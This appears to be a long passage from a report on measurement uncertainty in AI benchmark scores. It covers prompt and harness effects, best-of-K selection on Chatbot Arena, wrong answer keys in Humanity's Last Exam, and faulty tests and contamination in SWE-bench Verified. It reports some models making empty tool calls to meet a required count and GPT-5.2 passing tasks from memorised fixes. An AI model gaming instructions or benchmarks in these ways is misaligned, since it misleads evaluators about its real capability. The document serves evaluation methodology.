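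They also found that how well a format works for one model is only weakly correlated with how well it works for another, which matters more for leaderboards. If changing the prompt moves two models' scores by a standard deviation of 2 points each, with a correlation of 0.2, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 − 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 2) = 2.5 points, more than either score alone. Giving every model the same prompt is fair in one sense, but it does not remove the effect of the prompt from the comparison.

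The rankings in *Brittlebench* fit this. A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly tied models, so the rank correlations are more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.87 to 0.91 after Romanou and colleagues split words or put spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after they added quotation marks or line breaks.

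### The average prompt, one prompt, or the best prompt

Even with an agreed set of admissible prompts, a score can refer to three different quantities. Suppose the accuracies under four prompts are 83.9, 84.4, 84.8 and 85.3% (the middle two values are invented). The mean is 84.6% and the standard deviation is 0.6 points.

If the measurand is the average over all admissible prompts, the estimate is 84.6% and the prompt component is 0.6/√4 = 0.3 points, with three degrees of freedom. This measurand suits a buyer whose staff will each write their own prompts. The score under one employee's prompt could easily differ from the average by half a point or more, so a forecast of that score needs a prompt component of about 0.7 points.

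If the measurand is accuracy under one stated prompt, the estimate is the score under that prompt, and the prompt component of the uncertainty is zero. A developer who runs the same test every week wants this quantity, and so does a company that has already settled on a prompt.

If the measurand is accuracy under the best prompt, the natural estimate is 85.3%, but it is biased upward because the evaluator chose the prompt for its score. As with harnesses, she needs to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. For some safety purposes the worst prompt matters most, and choosing it by its score biases the estimate downward.

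### Moving calls from repeated runs to questions and prompts

To estimate the average over prompts, an evaluator with a fixed budget must divide her calls among questions, prompts and runs. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Messing simulated three ways of dividing them, using the pool of 200 MMLU questions.

1. Ask each question three times under one prompt. With 300 calls, this covers 100 questions.
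2. Ask each question once under one prompt. The same 300 calls cover the whole pool, with 100 left over.
3. Let the D study choose. It spent calls on new questions until the pool ran out, then on new prompts.

With a large budget, the third plan's typical error was half the first plan's. The third plan's 95% intervals contained the correct value at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. The first plan's intervals contained it 91 to 93% of the time. The second plan stopped improving once it had used all 200 questions.

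The halving is possible despite a prompt share of only 2.7% because it applies to a fixed pool. When a design includes every question in the pool, the choice of questions causes no error, and the prompt is one of the few sources left. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are still a sample, so the choice of questions still adds error. Extra prompts would have helped much less in that case, and writing new questions would have been a better use of money.

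Using only a few prompts also gives a poor estimate of the prompt component. Messing warns that with three prompts, an interval using the usual 1.96 multiplier contains the true value only 80 to 90% of the time. The GUM's larger coverage factor for few degrees of freedom therefore matters when the prompt component is large.

### The best of K configurations

How much a developer gains by publishing only the best of several scores follows from a short calculation. Let K configurations have the same true performance μ. Each observed score is μ + σZ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the Z's are independent draws from the standard normal curve. The highest score is μ + σ·max(Z₁, …, Z_K), so on average it exceeds μ by

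E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

For K = 2, the maximum is the average of the two Z's plus half the distance between them. The expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, so the expected maximum is 1/√π, or 0.56. For larger K, the chance that all the Z's are below some value z is Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a computer can calculate the expected maximum from that. It is 1.16 for five configurations, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for a hundred, so most of the gain comes from the first few attempts.

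Messing applied the formula to Chatbot Arena with K = 27, to match Meta's private tests of Llama 4. The data were 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model. Three AI graders each scored the matches under five prompts, and human votes were available for comparison. Chatbot Arena uses the Elo scale, on which a 56-point lead means an expected win rate of 58%.

| Method of scoring | Expected gain, 163 matches per model | Projected gain, 3,464 votes per model |
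|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One AI grader, one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three AI graders, five prompts | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

Since the multiplier for K = 27 is 2.0, a gain of 56 points implies σ = 28, and averaging over both prompts and graders lowers σ to 16. Averaging over only the prompts or only the graders lowers the gain only to 46 points. The last column projects these results to the median number of votes a model has at launch on the live leaderboard. With 21 times as many votes, the noise from the sampling of voters and matches shrinks to less than a quarter, but the noise from using a single grader and prompt does not shrink. At that size, averaging over graders and prompts removes more than four-fifths of the gain a developer could get by selection.

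The formula gives the whole gain only if the configurations are equally good and their errors are independent. If their true performances also vary, with a standard deviation τ, the winner scores highest partly through luck and partly because it is better. Its score is too high by E[max]·σ²/√(σ² + τ²) on average. When τ equals σ, 27 attempts inflate the score by 1.4σ instead of 2σ. Errors that all configurations share, such as errors from an unusually easy set of questions, do not affect which one wins, so they add nothing to the gain.

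The amount of inflation also depends on the measurand. If the measurand is average accuracy over prompts, the whole difference between the chosen prompt's higher score and that average is inflation, even when the prompt suits the model. For accuracy under the best prompt, only the part of the difference due to chance is inflation.

Selection is a bias, so it would be a mistake to give it a line in the budget and add its square to the others. It moves every published score in the same direction, and a wider interval would still be centred in the wrong place. With K = 27, an ordinary 95% interval around the best score contains the true value only about half the time, and almost every miss is too high. The best of 27 scores also has about half the standard deviation of a single score, so if the developer repeated the whole exercise, the winning scores would agree closely with one another, and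 nearly all would be about 2σ too high.

The right remedy is to subtract E[max]·σ and enter only the uncertainty of that correction in the budget. An outsider can do this only if the developer discloses how many configurations it tried and how much their scores varied. A cleaner solution is to retest the chosen configuration on new questions or with new votes and report only the second score. The retest should also use new graders, because if the configuration won because one grader happened to like its style, that grader will probably like it again.

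## Differences between harnesses: Terminal-Bench 2.0

Unlike a prompt, which is one piece of text, a harness affects every step an AI agent takes on a task. It supplies instructions and tools, controls how much of a command's output the model sees, shortens the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness's work into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. The benchmark often sets the time and memory limits, but a slow harness uses up more of the time.

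Models respond differently to the same harness, so one built around the behavior of one model family can put another at a disadvantage. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a harness that they could adjust for each family. Claude models did better when the instructions told them to make 50 or more tool calls, because they then spent less time reasoning about things they could have checked. Under the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number. Line numbers helped most models read a file but confused Grok.

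### The leaderboard and its intervals

Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Mike Merrill and colleagues, 2026) has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They include installing Windows 3.11 and building the game Doom for a MIPS processor. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a timed exam. The agent gets an instruction and a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The agent has limited processors, memory and time, and tests check the state of the container after it stops. Each task also comes with a solution known to work. *No More, No Less* (2026) reports that time limits in the later version 2.1 range from 6 to 200 minutes. The benchmark comes with a plain harness, Terminus 2, but developers often use their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

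In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. At five trials per task, these would cover about 50 of the 102 possible model-harness combinations, so the design is only partly crossed. Using combinations with matching settings, Messing estimated a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points for the model-by-harness interaction.

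Of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 17 models, the leaderboard's published intervals separate 4 and Messing's intervals separate none. The published intervals reflect only the spread of repeated trials within each of the 89 tasks. Messing's intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the interaction with the harness, so the harness alone may not explain why they fail to separate those four pairs.

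If a model solves 60% of the 89 tasks in one run, the usual formula gives a standard uncertainty of 5.2 points from the choice of tasks. Combining this with 3.5 points for the harness gives √(5.2² + 3.5²) = 6.3 points. The table extends the example to other measurands and to five runs, assuming that a third of the variance in single results comes from variation between runs of the same task.

| Measurand | One run | Five runs |
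|---|---|---|
| These 89 tasks, this harness | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| These 89 tasks, any comparable harness | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks like these, this harness | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Tasks like these, any comparable harness | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The leaderboard's intervals correspond to the first row. For someone who cares only about these 89 tasks but will use another harness, the harness is the largest component of uncertainty, and more runs do not reduce it.

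Even an uncertainty of 6.3 points is probably too low for a single score. The 3.5 points covers only how well a harness suits a particular model. If some harnesses are also better for every model, the uncertainty of a score from one harness should include that difference too. For example, a general effect with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise the total to 6.9 points.

### Which effects cancel in a comparison

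*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits each score into effects in the same way as generalizability theory:

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of model m, β_h is the general effect of harness h, γ_mh is their interaction, and ε is run noise. If models A and B both use harness h, the gap between their scores is

(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ah − γ_Bh) + run noise

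The general effect β_h has cancelled, like a grader's leniency, but the interactions remain.

The same algebra applies to time and memory limits. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the benchmark's limits and five times without them. The results for four of the models show the range.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
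| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

The 13 models gained 5.6 points on average, and this shared gain cancels in a comparison of two models run under the same limits. Their individual gains had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, some of it run noise, and this variation still affects the comparison. GPT-5.3 was 1.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits and 2.5 points behind without them. Neither gap is large enough to establish which model is better, but their order on a leaderboard would have changed.

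With an interaction of 3.5 points for each model, the harness contributes 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points to the uncertainty of the gap between two models. If both models score about 60% and their results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the choice of tasks contributes another 5.2 points, for a combined uncertainty of 7.2 points. The gap would then have to be about 14 points to be significant at the 95% level. Running both models in four harnesses and averaging the results would lower the combined uncertainty to 5.8 points.

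The general effect cancels only if both models use the same harness, and published scores often come from different ones. *TerminalWorld* (2026) collected developers' own Terminal-Bench scores to compare with scores on a new set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4% with Terminus 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9% with its developer's own agent. The 1.5-point gap therefore includes the whole difference between the two harnesses.

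### How large the interaction is elsewhere

Studies on other tasks also suggest that the fit between model and harness matters more than the harness's general quality. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses across seven models on a small set of hard tasks. Averaged over the models, no pair of harnesses differed, but for individual models the difference ranged from −14 to +9 points. But small sets exaggerate such differences. On a pool of tasks about ten times as large, with two runs in every harness, the 90% intervals for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ruled out any difference beyond 3.2 points.

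The fit may also depend on the kind of task. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran two models on 80 programming tasks, each in its developer's own harness and in a neutral one. Neither model did clearly better on average in either harness. But for Claude Opus 4.8, the harness that scored higher on tasks in existing code repositories scored lower on contest problems. This split by task type was exploratory and its interval is very wide, from about 10 to 57 points, so the result justifies testing for such an effect but not putting this estimate in an uncertainty budget.

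The interaction may also differ in size between models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, in a fully crossed design. On one measure of success, weaker models varied more between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between average score and spread, but on another measure the correlation was +0.16. An evaluator who applies the 3.5-point average to every model may therefore understate the interaction for some of them.

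In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 8 models on 54 benchmarks, with each model in both Terminus 2 and its developer's harness. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects (45 points against 9). This is less reassuring than it seems, because the models run from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, a much wider spread than between neighbours on a leaderboard, where a 9-point harness effect could easily decide the order. Codex also ran only OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether it is a good harness in general or merely suits those models.

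### Time limits, servers and crashes

Some of the apparent difference in quality between harnesses is a difference in speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that, under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times the standard time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Under the standard limits, over half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses.

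A time limit also lets the hardware affect the score. Gupta and colleagues saw two effects in their logs. When the servers that run the model were slow or rejected requests, the delays and retries used up time meant for the task. When several tasks shared one machine, they also shared its network connection, so software took longer to download. Either condition can last for a whole evaluation, so repeated runs on the same overloaded machines would give similar scores that are all too low.

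Evaluators also differ in how they count crashed trials. About 27% of the trials studied by Buchanan and colleagues ended in infrastructure errors, such as interruptions by the provider, and they set these aside when classifying outcomes. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever its cause. If 27% of trials crash at random and the agent solves 60% of the rest, it scores 60% under the first rule and 44% under the second. Rerunning the crashed trials would avoid most of this difference, if the agent did not cause the crashes.

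According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 engineering report on infrastructure noise found that infrastructure configuration alone can shift agents' coding scores. The makers of Terminal-Bench followed the report's method when they prepared version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Setting limits this way resembles measuring a gauge block at exactly 20 °C, where no correction for thermal expansion is needed. But it also changes the measurand, since an agent that needs seven hours now gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes, so a company whose agents work to a deadline may prefer the old limits.

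### Two implementations of one benchmark

Even with the same harness and hardware, two teams can run different versions of a benchmark under one name. Shi and colleagues, who converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, found that small differences in prompt templates, default settings, container images or scoring scripts can shift scores by several points. In their own version of GAIA2, another agent benchmark, the software never triggered events that the grader needed. On the four affected tasks that people reviewed, every agent timed out regardless of its actions.

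Terminal-Bench 2.0 has had several versions too. The Chinese developer Z.ai changed the containers to work properly with Claude Code, which had crashed where a small software package was missing. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, which changed individual scores by up to 12 points and models' rankings by up to three places.

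A difference between implementations can change one model's score and barely affect another's. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix problems in real code repositories. Gupta and colleagues found that its public containers still held later versions of the code, including the fixes, which an agent could find in the repository's history. Removing this material lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 54.0% to 54.5%, putting Gemini ahead. Because this is a known fault, the evaluator should use the clean containers rather than widen the interval.

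Shi and colleagues check their conversions by running the same agent with the same settings on the original and the converted benchmark, usually three times each. A conversion passes if the two averages agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. With only three runs on each version, this check can easily miss small differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the averages has a standard uncertainty of 1.6 points with four degrees of freedom, so even a 4-point shift would often go undetected. An evaluator who combines scores from two implementations should therefore include an uncertainty for the conversion, even if the conversion passed the check.

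### Part of the system or a nuisance

There are two defensible ways to treat the harness in an uncertainty budget. The first is to count it as part of the system under test. The measurand is then the score of, say, GPT-5.4 in a stated version of Codex, and differences between harnesses add no uncertainty. This suits a company that will buy the model and harness together and use them unchanged. It also fits the view of Guo and colleagues that performance is a property of the model and harness together. However, the result does not apply to the same model in another harness, and an update to Codex may make it out of date.

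The other option is to treat the harness as a nuisance and define the measurand as the model's average score over a range of reasonable harnesses. Messing's intervals use this definition, which suits a company that will build its own harness around the model. The evaluator must then say which harnesses count as reasonable. An average that includes poor harnesses may not describe any product in use, and a developer's own harness may not work with other developers' models. Six harnesses also leave only five degrees of freedom for estimating the general effect.

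Many evaluators instead run every model in one plain harness. *No More, No Less* used Terminus 2 to separate the effect of the model from that of the agent software. A shared harness removes the harness effect common to all models from comparisons, but each model's score still depends on how well Terminus 2 suits it. The evaluator can omit the harness component from the uncertainty budget by reporting the results as scores in Terminus 2, but if the table lists only model names, the uncertainty should include the interaction between model and harness.

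## Errors that repetition cannot reveal: wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

An evaluator can vary the prompt, the grader or the harness and see the effect on her scores, but she can't vary the answer key, because a benchmark has only one. Where the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark every time, so the error doesn't show up in the scatter of the scores. Estimating the size of this error takes a Type B evaluation.

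The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025.

### How many of the answers are wrong?

Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, with a 95% interval of ±3.7 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy.

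The organisers responded with their own review. A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of faulty questions in a health-focused subset at 18%. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty, which is closer to FutureHouse's method.

The two estimates are 11 points apart, three times FutureHouse's margin of error. The questions were not exactly the same, but changing the rule alone moves the organisers' figure by 7 points. Much of the gap is therefore definitional uncertainty about what counts as a wrong answer, which FutureHouse's interval does not cover.

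*HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked the benchmark with experts and AI cross-checks, and published a revised version. The first stage confirmed 668 questions as correct. Not all the others are wrong, since a question can fail such a check merely because its answer is hard to confirm. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the benchmark. Both earlier estimates fall within that range, although they cover only some subjects.

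HLE probably has so many wrong answers because its makers wanted questions that leading language models failed. A wrong key helps a question through such a filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. If the models fail 10% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones, about 95 sound questions and 48 faulty ones survive. The share of wrong keys has gone from 5% to a third, even though nobody became more careless. (These numbers are invented.)

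### What a wrong key costs a model

The error rate is not yet a correction to the score. Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's chance of giving the truly correct answer to one of them, and g its chance of giving the answer in the key. The wrong keys then lower the score by

e(a − g)

The gains in *HLE-Verified* suggest that a − g was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the eight models. With e between 18% and 29%, the loss would be 5 to 12 points.

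The formula also shows why the effect of wrong keys doesn't cancel when two models take the same test. Suppose that 20% of the keys are wrong, that neither model ever matches a wrong key, and that the models correctly answer 60% and 40% of the questions, whether the key is right or wrong. They score 48% and 32%, so the better model loses 12 points, the weaker one loses 8, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. The loss grows as models improve, and a model that never matches a wrong key can't score above 80%.

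An evaluator who has kept the models' answers should regrade them when a corrected answer key becomes available. Most benchmarks' answer keys have not been audited, and for those she has to use her judgment to estimate the correction to the score.

### From bounds to a standard uncertainty

Suppose that a benchmark's makers checked their answers more carefully than HLE's did. The evaluator judges that at most 10% of the keys are wrong, and that each wrong key lowers her model's score by at most 0.4 of a mark on average. Key errors then lower the score by between 0 and 4 points. If she has no reason to prefer any value in that range, she gives the loss a rectangular distribution. The best correction is the midpoint, +2 points, and its standard uncertainty is the half-width divided by √3, or 2/√3 = 1.15 points, as with the gauge block's temperature limits.

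JCGM works through the same problem in chemistry. In a titration, a chemist adds a reagent until a signal shows that the reaction is complete, and always adds slightly too much. If the excess lies anywhere between zero and C, the chemist corrects for C/2 and enters an uncertainty of C/√12. With C equal to 4 points, the correction is again 2 points and the uncertainty 1.15 points.

Other beliefs about the same range lead to different entries.

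| What the evaluator believes about the loss | Correction | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 4 points, all equally likely (rectangular) | +2 | 2/√3 = 1.15 |
| Most likely near 2, with the chance falling steadily to zero at 0 and 4 (triangular) | +2 | 2/√6 = 0.82 |
| Normal curve, with 0 and 4 three standard deviations from the centre | +2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Small losses most likely, with a 5% chance of more than 4 (half of a normal curve) | +1.6 | 1.2 |
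| Normal curve, with an even chance that the loss is between 1 and 3 | +2 | 1.48 × 1 = 1.5 |

The triangular distribution suits an evaluator who thinks the extremes are unlikely, as they would be here if a loss of 4 points required both the highest error rate and the largest loss per error. JCGM finds the variances in the first three rows surprisingly similar, given how much more knowledge the narrower distributions require. The exact position of the bounds also matters little. If the half-width of 2 points could be off by 0.6 points in either direction, the standard uncertainty would rise by less than 5%.

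The last row is useful when consulting experts, who may find it easier to give a range with an even chance of containing the value than to give absolute limits. For a normal distribution, the standard uncertainty is 1.48 times the half-width of that range. If the range has a two-in-three chance of containing the value, the standard uncertainty equals the half-width.

With several experts, the evaluator should give each the same sample of questions and collect their ranges before they talk to one another. Suppose three experts give even-odds ranges of 1 to 3, 0 to 2, and 2 to 5 points. Averaging the midpoints gives a correction of +2.2 points. To find the uncertainty, the evaluator averages the variances implied by the three ranges (3.1), then adds the variance between the midpoints (1.1) because the widths alone don't reflect disagreement among the experts. The resulting uncertainty is √4.2,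 or about 2.0 points.

An interval published by someone else is simpler to convert to a standard uncertainty. JCGM advises assuming a normal distribution unless the publisher says otherwise, and dividing the half-width by 1.64 for a 90% interval, 1.96 for 95% or 2.58 for 99%. Dividing FutureHouse's 3.7 points by 1.96 gives a standard uncertainty of 1.9 points in the error rate. Evaluators who use this figure should add a separate component for the choice of rule, since that choice changed the organisers' estimate by 7 points.

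### The effect on the budget

If a model scores 60% on 1,000 questions, the choice of questions contributes 1.5 points of uncertainty to its generalized accuracy. The judged correction raises the estimate to 62% and contributes another 1.15 points, for a combined uncertainty of √(1.5² + 1.15²) = 1.9 points. For benchmark accuracy after ten runs, run noise might contribute only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the answer key.

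When one rectangular component dominates like this, the usual coverage factor of 2 is too large. It would give 62 ± 2.3%, which extends beyond the evaluator's original limits of 60% and 64%. For a rectangular distribution, a factor of 1.65 covers 95%, which gives an interval of 62 ± 1.9%.

She also has to say how far she trusts the 1.15. If she thinks it could be off by a quarter, the GUM's rule gives 0.5/0.25² = 8 degrees of freedom. If she thinks it could be off by half, the rule gives 2 degrees of freedom, the coverage factor rises to 4.3, and the interval becomes ±4.9 points, which makes no sense for a loss that cannot exceed 4. An evaluator who doubts her figure that much does not believe the limits she set, and should widen them. If she is practically certain of them, JCGM allows her to treat the standard uncertainty as exactly known.

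### When the errors can also help

A model may also gain from a wrong key if it learned the same misconception as the question's author or saw the published answers in training. Then g can exceed a, and the loss becomes a gain. If the net effect could be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4, the correction falls from +2 to +1 and the standard uncertainty from the key rises from 1.15 to 1.7. If a gain of 4 is as plausible as a loss of 4, the correction is zero and the evaluator would publish the original score, but with an uncertainty from the key of 2.3, twice the initial 1.15.

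The easiest way to find wrong answer keys is to review the questions that almost every model gets wrong, but this misses the errors that raise models' scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly and checked those questions by hand. The check found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other exams. But if most of the models give the same wrong answer as the key, the question looks easy and nobody reviews it. Correcting keys this way can therefore only raise scores on average, and the errors that remain are more likely to be in the models' favour.

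Auditing a random sample avoids this bias. Suppose that experts check 200 questions and find that the model lost 6 marks because of wrong keys and gained 2 that it didn't deserve. The net loss is 4 in 200, or 2 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points, which is larger than the judged value of 1.15. The experts would have to check about 300 questions to match that value, but the audit doesn't depend on anyone's choice of limits.

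### Faulty tests and remembered answers in SWE-bench Verified

Both directions of error appear in the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI added it to the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

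In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 problems.

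A model could still pass some of these tests if it remembered the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled which software version introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

These counts are enough for a rough Type B evaluation, if the 31 problems all belong to the 82. The faulty tests may have lowered GPT-5.2's score by up to 51 problems, or 10.2 points. Memory may have raised it by up to 31 problems that GPT-5.2 would have failed under fair tests, or 6.2 points. Taking the midpoint of each range, the net correction is 5.1 − 3.1 = +2 points. If the two corrections were independent, the standard uncertainty would be 3.4 points, but they probably are not. The more of these problems GPT-5.2 could have solved without memory, the more it lost on the 51 and the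 less it gained from memory on the 31, so both corrections move upward together. With full correlation, the standard uncertainty is 4.7 points.

By comparison, the best published score rose by 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The estimate also excludes any help from memory on the other 418 problems. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. That seems right, because the score is of little use for measuring recent progress when an uncertainty component is that large and that poorly known.

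### Contamination, changing models and tests run once

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It usually raises scores, so the correction for it is negative. Testing the model on fresh versions of the questions, as in *CleanScore*, can provide a direct estimate. Another approach is to check what the model has memorized. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for some problems.

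A probe of this kind can bound how much memory adds to the score. If a model recalls 10% of the problems and would have solved half of those anyway, memory has added at most 5 points. If the evaluator treats every value from 0 to 5 as equally likely, they can subtract 2.5 points from the score and enter a standard uncertainty of 5/√12 = 1.4 points. However, the 10% may be too low, because a model can have seen a problem and benefited from it without being able to recite it.

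A provider may also change the model behind an interface without changing the model's name. This adds uncertainty if the score is supposed to hold for the following months or if a long evaluation runs across the change, but not if the measurand is the model's performance on the day of the test. JCGM suggests looking for drift by splitting a series of observations in half and comparing the averages. Evaluators can make a similar check by running a fixed set of questions at the beginning and end of an evaluation.

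The check needs enough runs to detect small shifts. In the earlier example with 198 questions, benchmark accuracy from one run had an uncertainty of 1.4 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has an uncertainty of 2 points, and a drop of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs each time, the uncertainty of the difference falls to 0.6 points. If the check finds no shift, she can still include a component for a shift too small to detect. Limits of ±1.2 points, for example, give an uncertainty of 0.7 points. Past changes between dated versions of the same model would help her judge whether larger shifts are likely after the test.

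Some evaluations cost so much that the evaluator runs them only once and cannot measure how much scores vary between runs. For a single reading, JCGM recommends using the variance from earlier repeated measurements with the same instrument or, failing that, the known variances of similar instruments. Suppose that five comparable models have had repeated runs on the benchmark, with standard deviations of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Their root mean square, 1.8 points, is the estimated standard deviation for the new model. The five values typically differ from their average by about a third of that average, which suggests 0.5/0.33², or between 4 and 5, degrees of freedom. The comparison models should have scores and settings similar to the new model's, because run noise depends on both.

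### Are these numbers invented?

A sceptic will object that the evaluator guessed the limits of 0 and 4 points, and that dividing by √3 only makes the guess look scientific. Some statisticians would go further and refuse to assign a probability to a fixed fault in an answer key, because they allow probabilities only for events that can recur.

JCGM answers that probability can also express a degree of belief. An evaluator who admits that an offset may exist and may matter knows something about its size, and she can express that knowledge as a distribution. Leaving the offset out is also a judgement, and usually a worse one, because it amounts to entering zero with complete certainty.

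The GUM also replies that a standard deviation calculated from a few readings is itself uncertain, as the gauge block example showed. Its table for normally distributed observations includes these values.

| Number of observations | Uncertainty of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 50 | 10% |

A standard deviation calculated from the overall scores of three runs is about as uncertain as one estimated by judgement that could be off by half. Few people would call the calculated value invented, so this much uncertainty is not a reason to dismiss the judged value as invented.

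This reply is partly right, but it treats the two kinds of error as alike. Chance makes a calculated standard deviation too large about as often as too small, whereas people who judge their own uncertainty tend to make it too small. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published estimates in physics with later, better values. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value lay outside an interval that should have missed it only 2% of the time. In seven other groups of estimates, this share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

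In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by its combined standard uncertainty.

| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
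| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

An interval would have to extend 7.2 combined uncertainties in each direction, instead of 2, to cover 95% of the differences between measurements of physical constants.

The published uncertainties in these records mix Type A and Type B evaluations, so the records do not show that Type B is worse. Youden reported in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when physicists relied on repeated observations alone, the difference between two laboratories was almost always a large multiple of the error that either had calculated. Most of the missing error was systematic, and a laboratory that had included even a rough judgement of it would have stated a more realistic uncertainty. Judgement can also miss effects. During the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, nobody suspected that leakage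 currents from a local electric railway were disturbing the magnets and shifting the measured mass of the Z boson.

The sceptic is therefore right to distrust small judged uncertainties, but not to leave the component out. JCGM opposes inflating the standard uncertainty to be safe. Assigning it few degrees of freedom expresses the doubt more honestly. The disagreements that Bailey found for physical constants follow a t-distribution with about 2 degrees of freedom, which is the number the GUM assigns to an uncertainty known only to within 50%. An evaluator without firm limits could reasonably start with 2. If she cannot defend any value for the uncertainty, she can name the effect and state that the total excludes it, so that readers at least know the interval is too narrow.

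Practice with feedback seems to help. Bailey looked separately at six national laboratories with long experience of comparing their results, including NIST and its British and German counterparts. Their disagreements nearly followed a normal distribution for physical standards such as length and mass. In chemical analysis, where samples are messier, they had far more large disagreements than a normal distribution would give. Benchmarks are probably more like chemical analysis. AI evaluators could get similar feedback by having several teams write down limits for the key errors in an unaudited benchmark, then paying for an audit and checking whether the errors fell within each team's limits.

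## Correcting a pass rate for grader mistakes: Monte Carlo propagation

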